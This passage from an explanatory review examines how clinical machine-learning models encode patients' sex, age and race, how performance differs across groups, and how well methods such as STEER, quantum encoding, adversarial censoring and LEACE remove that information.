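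A hospital would likewise have to test both for ICU embeddings. Embeddings may be especially easy to link if the network was trained, as Liu and colleagues' was, to give similar embeddings to recordings of the same person.

### Leaving an attribute out does not make a model fair

Developers sometimes withhold sex or race from a model in the hope that it will treat everyone alike, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. The probe results undermine this approach. If men and women with the same needs received different care in the past, a network could learn to repeat the difference without receiving a patient's sex.

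However, encoding alone doesn't show that a model makes more errors for one group than another. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found both encoding and unequal errors in a chest X-ray model that had never received demographic labels. A linear probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.92, and the model missed disease more often in women, younger adults and Black patients. These gaps were larger than those of three radiologists, who were also worse than the model at guessing age and race. Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoding might explain the errors, but finding both in one model is weak evidence of a causal link. The erasure experiment is stronger evidence because the gaps changed when the researchers altered the encoding.

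Performance can also differ between demographic groups without hidden layers that encode them. SOFA-2, an updated version of the SOFA score, is a fixed formula with no hidden layers. In 2026, *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested it on 64,015 patients in MIMIC-IV. The score's ability to distinguish patients who died from those who survived declined substantially with age, and was lower for patients whose main language was not English.

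Machine-learning models also perform worse on older patients. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, from October 2026, a model that predicts death within 30 days had an AUC of 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.853 for those aged 80 or over. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction*, also from 2026, reports an AUC of 0.935 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.826 for those above 80, but only a small difference between men (0.877) and women (0.864).

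A model can have a lower AUC in older patients without being biased. A few young patients are desperately ill and most will recover, so they are easy to rank by risk. Older patients' risks may be closer together, which would lower the AUC of even a perfect model.

Missed deaths are easier to interpret as a harm. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) compares four methods of predicting ICU deaths. The methods missed 27% to 36% of deaths among patients aged 60 and over, but 12% to 19% among younger adults. The best method nearly eliminated the difference between men and women, but still had an age gap of 12.6 percentage points.

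A lack of information about age could also cause such a gap. Suppose two groups of patients have identical measurements, but the risk of death is 10% in the younger group and 20% in the older one. A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would predict something like 15% for both, underestimating the risk for older patients. Encoding age would let it correct this error. In the X-ray experiment, however, removing age narrowed most of the age gaps. Researchers therefore need to measure for each task whether encoding an attribute helps or harms a group, ideally by comparing encoding and error rates in the same networks.

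Such comparisons need many patients. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examines a mortality LSTM trained on MIMIC-IV, with demographics among its inputs, and divides patients into as many as 30 groups by ethnicity, gender and insurance. The test set contains 494 deaths, an average of about 16 per group when there are 30 groups. If the model missed 4 of 16 deaths in one group, its true miss rate for that group could plausibly be from 10% to 50%.

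Collecting more data doesn't reliably close gaps in performance between patient groups. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), researchers trained models for eICU and MIMIC-IV with added data from other sources, and the effects varied widely between racial groups. In one MIMIC-IV experiment, performance for Hispanic patients fell by more than it rose for any other group.

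## Attempts to remove the attributes

Leaving sex, age and race out of a network's inputs doesn't keep them out of its hidden layers, so a developer who wants them gone has to remove them deliberately. Liao and Voldman end their study with a method for this, called STEER. It trains a network to concentrate information about sex, age or race in one small part of its hidden representation, so that the developer can discard that part.

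### A representation in two parts

STEER uses a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the patient's table into hidden numbers called latents, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the table from them. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a range of likely values for each latent instead of one exact value, and training keeps these ranges close to a standard bell curve.

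The network has five jobs during training:

1. The encoder turns the table *x* into a sensitive part, *b*, and a non-sensitive part, *z*. For a single attribute, *b* is one number per hour.
2. The decoder rebuilds the table from *b* and *z* together.
3. A small classifier predicts the attribute, *a*, from *b* alone.
4. Another small network forecasts the SOFA score from *z* alone.
5. An adversary, which is a classifier trained alongside the rest, estimates how strongly *b* and *z* depend on each other, and the encoder learns to reduce that dependence.

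After training, the developer can delete *b* or replace it with noise, then forecast from *z*. The method requires the patients' true sex, age or race only during training.

Training maximises

L = (β/T) × (E[log p(*x* | *z*, *b*)] − KL[q(*z*, *b* | *x*) ‖ p(*z*, *b*)]) + α × E[log p(*a* | *b*)] − γ × KL[q(*z*, *b*) ‖ q(*z*) ∏ⱼ q(*b*ⱼ)] − θ × L_ctp

Here T is the length of the stay in hours, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. L_ctp is the error on the clinical task, which the base models were also trained to reduce.

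| Weight | Value | What its term rewards |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.0001 | Rebuilding the table, with latents close to a standard bell curve |
| α | 0.5 | Predicting the attribute from *b* |
| γ | 0.5 | Independence between *b* and *z* |
| θ | 1, 5 or 10 | Forecasting the SOFA score from *z* |

Raising θ from 1 to 5 lowered the SOFA error for sex from 1.91 to 1.78 points and the AUC for predicting sex from *b* from 0.828 to 0.808. Both measures also fell for age and race. At θ = 10, however, the error for age went back up to 1.87, so chance differences between training runs may be about as large as the effect of θ.

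The best results came from θ = 5 with the first term divided by T, which stops long stays from dominating it.

| Attribute | AUC from the raw series | AUC from *b* | Share of the AUC | Retained share | SOFA error (1.69 without STEER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.817 | 95.3% | 89% | 1.75 (+3.6%) |
| Age | 0.876 | 0.841 | 96.0% | 91% | 1.73 (+2.4%) |
| Race | 0.833 | 0.755 | 90.6% | 77% | 1.76 (+4.1%) |

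Liao and Voldman report the percentages in the fourth column, which range from 90.6% to 96.0%. The retained share, which counts only the part of each AUC above chance, is lower, particularly for race.

The added error is small, but its cause is unclear. An autoencoder may simply forecast SOFA scores slightly less accurately than the TCN that set the 1.69 benchmark. Training the same autoencoder with α and γ set to zero would show how much of the added error comes from separating out the attribute.

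Handling all three attributes at once raised the forecasting error much more. With α at 0.5, the error was 1.90 points and the AUCs from *b* were 0.752 for sex, 0.764 for age and 0.747 for race. With α at 2, the AUCs rose to between 0.769 and 0.806, and the error rose to 2.09. With α at 5, the error reached 2.91, and the AUCs for sex and age were slightly lower than at 2. Judging by the study's breakdown of SOFA scores among sepsis patients, forecasting the average score for everyone would give an error of a little over 3 points, so the network with α at 5 did only slightly better than that.

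### What the other part still holds

In STEER, deleting *b* conceals an attribute such as sex only if *z* does not also predict it, so a high AUC from *b* does not by itself show that the method works. The study's main text reports how well *b* predicts each attribute and how well *z* forecasts the SOFA score, but not how well *z* predicts the attributes.

The third term of the formula doesn't fill this gap, because it makes *z* independent of *b*, not of the attribute. Suppose *b* and *z* are single numbers drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, and a patient is a woman when their sum is positive. The third term is then 0, its ideal value, but *z* and *b* each alone predict sex with an AUC of 0.83.

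Some of the signal is likely to remain in *z* even in less contrived cases. The sensitive part never predicted an attribute as well as the raw series did, so some of the information was either lost or ended up elsewhere. The SOFA forecast also depends on *z*, so *z* has to contain information about creatinine, which is a clue to both sex and age. The decoder also benefits from haemoglobin in *z*, though β gives the decoder little influence.

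A probe on *z* would show whether it still encodes the attributes, without retraining the autoencoder. If the probe scored close to 0.5 for sex, and a nonlinear probe did no better, STEER would have removed sex from *z*. Liao and Voldman's 2023 preprint said a developer could use the method to "eliminate" the influence of sensitive information. The published version uses "mitigate", which is still a stronger claim than the main tables can support.

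### Scrambling the record four hours at a time

Thakur and colleagues tried to protect patients by scrambling the time series before any network processes it. A hospital would share only the scrambled data, which other researchers would use to train their networks.

Their method splits each variable separately into four-hour segments, so 48 hourly heart rates become 12 segments of four numbers. It then replaces each set of four with four new numbers. They tested two ways of making the replacement.

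The simpler way, random projection, multiplies the segment by a 4 × 4 table of random numbers. Each new value is a weighted sum of the four original hourly values. Suppose a patient's rescaled heart rates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, and the first row of the random table is 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.2. The first new value is 0.10 − 0.12 + 0.56 − 0.10, or 0.44. The other three rows might give 0.46, −0.15 and 0.21, and the rise and fall in the original segment is no longer visible.

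Random quantum encoding passes the segment through a small quantum circuit, simulated on an ordinary computer. Each of the segment's four values sets the angle of one quantum bit. The circuit then rotates the bits by random angles and links them, and measuring each bit gives a new value.

The table shows how much performance fell relative to networks trained on the original data. "Task" means predicting death, or acute respiratory failure in eICU. "Sex" means predicting sex with a linear probe on the trained network.

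| Dataset | Quantum: task | Quantum: sex | Projection: task | Projection: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 3.5% | 20.1% | 15.3% | 23.5% |
| PhysioNet 2012 | 5.1% | 22.7% | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| eICU | 2.1% | 23.1% | 12.5% | 31.1% |

Quantum encoding offers a better trade-off than random projection because it hid nearly as much information about sex and reduced performance on the clinical task much less.

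### How to read a 20% drop

These percentages understate the effect if the scores are AUCs, because guessing still gives 0.5. From 0.75, the largest possible drop is 33%. A drop of 20% takes 0.75 down to 0.60 and removes 60% of the classifier's advantage over guessing. In general, if *A* is the original AUC and *d* is the relative drop, then

share of the advantage lost = *d* × *A* / (*A* − 0.5)

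For the 25 disorders in MIMIC-III, the linear probe's original AUC was about 0.7. Quantum encoding lowered it by 12.5%, to about 0.61, which removed 44% of the probe's advantage over chance. Random projection lowered it by 18.75%, to about 0.57, which removed 66%.

Drops in AUC on the clinical task should also be measured relative to chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. If a mortality network had an AUC of 0.85 on the original data, a 3.5% drop would remove about 9% of its advantage over chance. A 15.3% drop would remove 37%, which few hospitals would accept.

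A linear probe is also a weak attack. Thakur and colleagues separately trained their full networks to predict sex from the encoded data, which is what an outside researcher would receive. On MIMIC-III, quantum encoding lowered the AUC by only 13.7%. An original AUC of 0.80, for example, would fall to 0.69.

### Undoing the encoding

A random 4 × 4 matrix almost always has an inverse, so random projection with one almost never destroys information, and anyone who knows the matrix can recover every original value. Thakur and colleagues accept that an attacker could work out the matrix from a single pair of original and encoded data. The attacker would strictly need four different segments, but one MIMIC-III patient with 60 variables provides 720.

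In eICU, random projection lowered the score for predicting sex directly from the data by 33.3% on average. If the original AUC was between 0.75 and 0.80, networks trained on the projected data did hardly better than guessing, although the projected data contained all the information about sex that the original did.

Thakur and colleagues consider quantum encoding irreversible in theory, because different states of the quantum bits can give the same measurement and an attacker would also have to guess the circuit's design. They infer this from how the encoding works rather than from an attempted attack. However, the encoding is a fixed rule that turns four numbers into four others, so someone with many matched inputs and outputs could train a network to approximate the reverse.

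The risk grows when hospitals collaborate. A network can learn from several hospitals' encoded data only if they all use the same circuit, so Thakur and colleagues suggest agreeing on its settings beforehand. Each hospital could then encode its own patients' data, train a classifier to predict their known sex and diagnoses, and apply it to the other hospitals' encoded data.

### Censoring during training

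Another approach changes how the network learns. Song and Shmatikov tested adversarial censoring, in which a second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the hidden representation while the main network learns to defeat it. With encoder *E*, task classifier *C*, discriminator *D*, hidden representation *z*, sensitive attribute *s* and task label *y*, training solves

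min over *E*, *C* of max over *D* of: E[γ log p(*s* | *z*) − log p(*y* | *z*)]

The discriminator is trained to maximize the first logarithm, while the encoder is trained to minimize it and, with the task classifier, to maximize the second. The weight γ sets the importance of hiding the attribute relative to performing the task.

They also tested an information-theoretic version that replaces the discriminator with a penalty on how much information the hidden representation carries about the attribute and, more broadly, about the input.

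The table shows what censoring did to the Charlson index task and to the attack on age in the Heritage Health records.

| | Task accuracy | Accuracy for age group | Age group after de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 66.3% | 16.0% | – |
| No censoring | 84.3% | 32.5% | – |
| Adversarial censoring | 80.2% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Information-theoretic censoring | 82.6% | 26.6% | 27.1% |

Adversarial censoring removed only about 3% of the attacker's advantage over guessing, but 23% of the network's advantage on its own task. The information-theoretic version removed more of the attacker's advantage and less of the network's, but still left the attacker with nearly two-thirds of the original advantage.

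Earlier work had reported much better results for adversarial censoring. Song and Shmatikov attribute the difference to the attacker. The earlier test used logistic regression, which is weaker than the discriminator the network was trained to defeat. They trained a new attacker with the same design as the discriminator, and it succeeded in inferring the censored attributes.

De-censoring can recover more of the attribute from censored representations. The attacker first trains an ordinary network to predict the attribute from other people's records, which produces representations that make the attribute easy to read. The attacker then trains a small network to convert censored representations into that form, and predicts the attribute from the result. In the health records, little was left to recover. On photographs of faces, adversarial censoring lowered the accuracy of predicting race from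 62.2% to 53.3%, and de-censoring raised it to 59.4%, compared with 42.5% for guessing.

Stronger censoring didn't reliably help. In the face experiment, raising γ made race easier to infer, possibly because the discriminator came to dominate training.

Censoring one layer can also leave the others exposed. Strongly censoring the last layer of a network that recognised gender from faces lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a network that Song and Shmatikov built on the second-to-last layer to identify individuals was still about 5 points more accurate than one trained from scratch. Equally strong censoring of the first layer blocked this kind of reuse but lowered accuracy on the original task by 45 points. Earlier layers are therefore a concern if a hospital releases the whole network, but not if it shares only last-layer embeddings.

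### Linear erasure

Unlike censoring, linear erasure does not require retraining the network. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced its best-known form, least-squares concept erasure, which alters the hidden representation so that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from it.

The method relies on a simple fact. If men and women have the same average for every feature, they also have the same average for every weighted sum of features, and the best a linear classifier can do is give everyone the same score. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible. For a representation *E* with mean μ and covariance Σ, He and colleagues write it as

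r(*E*) = *E* − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (*E* − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula centres the features, rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, picks out the part that lies along the one direction in which men and women differ on average (P), converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. Fitting the formula requires patients whose sex is known, but it can then be applied to any patient. If the sex of every patient is known, *LEACE* gives a version that changes the features less, by subtracting only the average difference between the groups.

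The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used for fitting, so a probe may do somewhat better than guessing on new patients. Equal averages also don't make two groups identical. If a feature averages zero in both men and women but varies more among women, a classifier that uses the distance from zero can still tell them apart to some extent.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* found the second limit with sex in chest X-rays. *Shortcut or Overlap?* measured it for age in eye photographs, using LEACE and a simpler projection that removes the average differences without rescaling. Linear probes failed after both methods, scoring between 0.44 and 0.49. The table shows how well a network with one hidden layer could still identify people aged 60 and over.

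| Dataset and network | AUC before erasure | After projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PAPILA (420 eyes)** | | | |
| RETFound | 0.896 | 0.801 | 0.774 |
| DINOv2 | 0.835 | 0.610 | 0.634 |
| Dual-IFM | 0.841 | 0.598 | 0.689 |
| **ODIR-5K (6,713 eyes)** | | | |
| RETFound | 0.722 | 0.715 | 0.721 |
| DINOv2 | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.687 |
| Dual-IFM | 0.693 | 0.675 | 0.679 |

On the larger dataset, the nonlinear network could predict the attributes almost as well after erasure as before. In RETFound, the AUC fell by 0.001 after LEACE. Sex was harder to predict after erasure on the smaller dataset, where the AUC was between 0.43 and 0.57, so the result seems to depend on the attribute and the data as much as on the method.

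### When the attribute is related to the outcome

He et al. prove that two kinds of erasure conflict when an attribute is associated with the clinical outcome, even if everyone uses linear classifiers. Global erasure makes the attribute unpredictable across all patients. Task-conditional erasure makes it unpredictable among patients with the same outcome, and so targets conditional leakage, the information about the attribute beyond what the outcome reveals. With such an attribute, no representation can achieve both against linear classifiers and still let them predict the outcome.

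The invented death rates used earlier, 12% for older patients and 6% for younger ones, can illustrate the proof. Suppose a linear risk score averages *m* among survivors and *m* + *d* among patients who died, whatever their age. The average is then *m* + 0.12*d* for older patients and *m* + 0.06*d* for younger ones. Global erasure requires these averages to be equal, so either *d* is zero and the score can't predict death, or the score has to treat the age groups differently. If *d* stays the same in both groups, older patients must score 0.06*d* lower on average than younger patients with the same outcome, which is conditional leakage.

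He and colleagues tested this on the New Zealand chest X-rays, where the association between a collapsed lung and a chest tube is very strong (β = 0.77, compared with 0.06 in the invented example). They also tested a remedy, TC-LEACE. It finds one direction that separates images with a tube from those without among patients with a collapsed lung, finds another among patients without one, and removes both. It keeps the information about the tube that follows from the diagnosis itself.

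The table shows AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. The last two rows measure how well an attacker can detect a tube among images with the same diagnosis.

| | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
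| Chest tube, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's performance by 0.176, while TC-LEACE reduced it by 0.042 and gave about the same protection against the best attacker. After LEACE, the linear classifier also detected treated lungs less well than untreated ones, the reverse of the original pattern. Both methods reduced the nonlinear classifier's performance only slightly. Neither stopped the best attacker, so LEACE had mostly hidden the information from linear classifiers without removing it.

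The advantage of TC-LEACE depends on a strong association between the attributes. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, such as smiling and high cheekbones. TC-LEACE clearly reduced the loss only in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, and was very slightly worse in the most weakly associated third. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

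They also found that an existing defence, proposed for medical images, could make an attribute easier to recover. The defence subtracts the average difference between groups, using each patient's true attribute. On the X-rays, it raised a nonlinear attacker's AUC for detecting the tube by 0.066 to 0.142 among images with the same diagnosis.

### Erasure in ICU networks

STEER and Thakur and colleagues' encoding were tested on ICU time series. Song and Shmatikov used health records without hourly measurements, and the erasure results from He and colleagues and from *Shortcut or Overlap?* come from images. Those results may not carry over to an ICU network.

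According to the formula that He and colleagues derive, global erasure would reduce a mortality network's accuracy very little. With equal numbers of older and younger patients and the invented death rates of 12% and 6%, erasing age would lower an AUC of 0.88 by only about 0.003. This assumes that the score separates deaths from survivals equally well in both age groups and that erasure doesn't change the ranking within them.

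The effect on individual patients could matter more. Liao and Voldman's LSTM and transformer have a linear output layer, so global erasure of age just before it would make the average predicted log-odds of dying the same for older and younger patients. If older patients die twice as often, the network would underestimate their risk or overestimate that of younger patients.

TC-LEACE would preserve part of this difference, but probably not all of it. It would give older and younger survivors the same average score, even if the older survivors had been at higher risk. Conditioning on the outcome is therefore better suited to detecting a collapsed lung, which is either present or absent, than to predicting death.

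Linear erasure is also hard to apply in practice because the error it leaves on new patients grows with the number of features divided by the number of patients used for fitting. The LSTM produces 24,576 numbers for a 48-hour stay, and the mortality networks probably had fewer than 20,000 stays. A researcher would have to work with a single hour or an average over hours, which reduces the count to 512. TC-LEACE needs enough patients in every combination of attribute and outcome as well. If Black patients in the Boston cohort died at the average rate, only about 310 of their stays ended in death, and some of those would be needed for testing.

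Sex would be a sensible attribute to remove first because it is probably less closely tied to survival than age. A researcher could fit LEACE to the last layer of one of the nine networks, leave the output layer unchanged, and measure the clinical error and the AUC for sex from both a linear and a nonlinear probe. If the nonlinear probe still scored close to 0.85, a hospital sharing those embeddings would have gained almost no privacy. Erasure failed in this way for age in the larger set of eye photographs, where the AUC barely changed.
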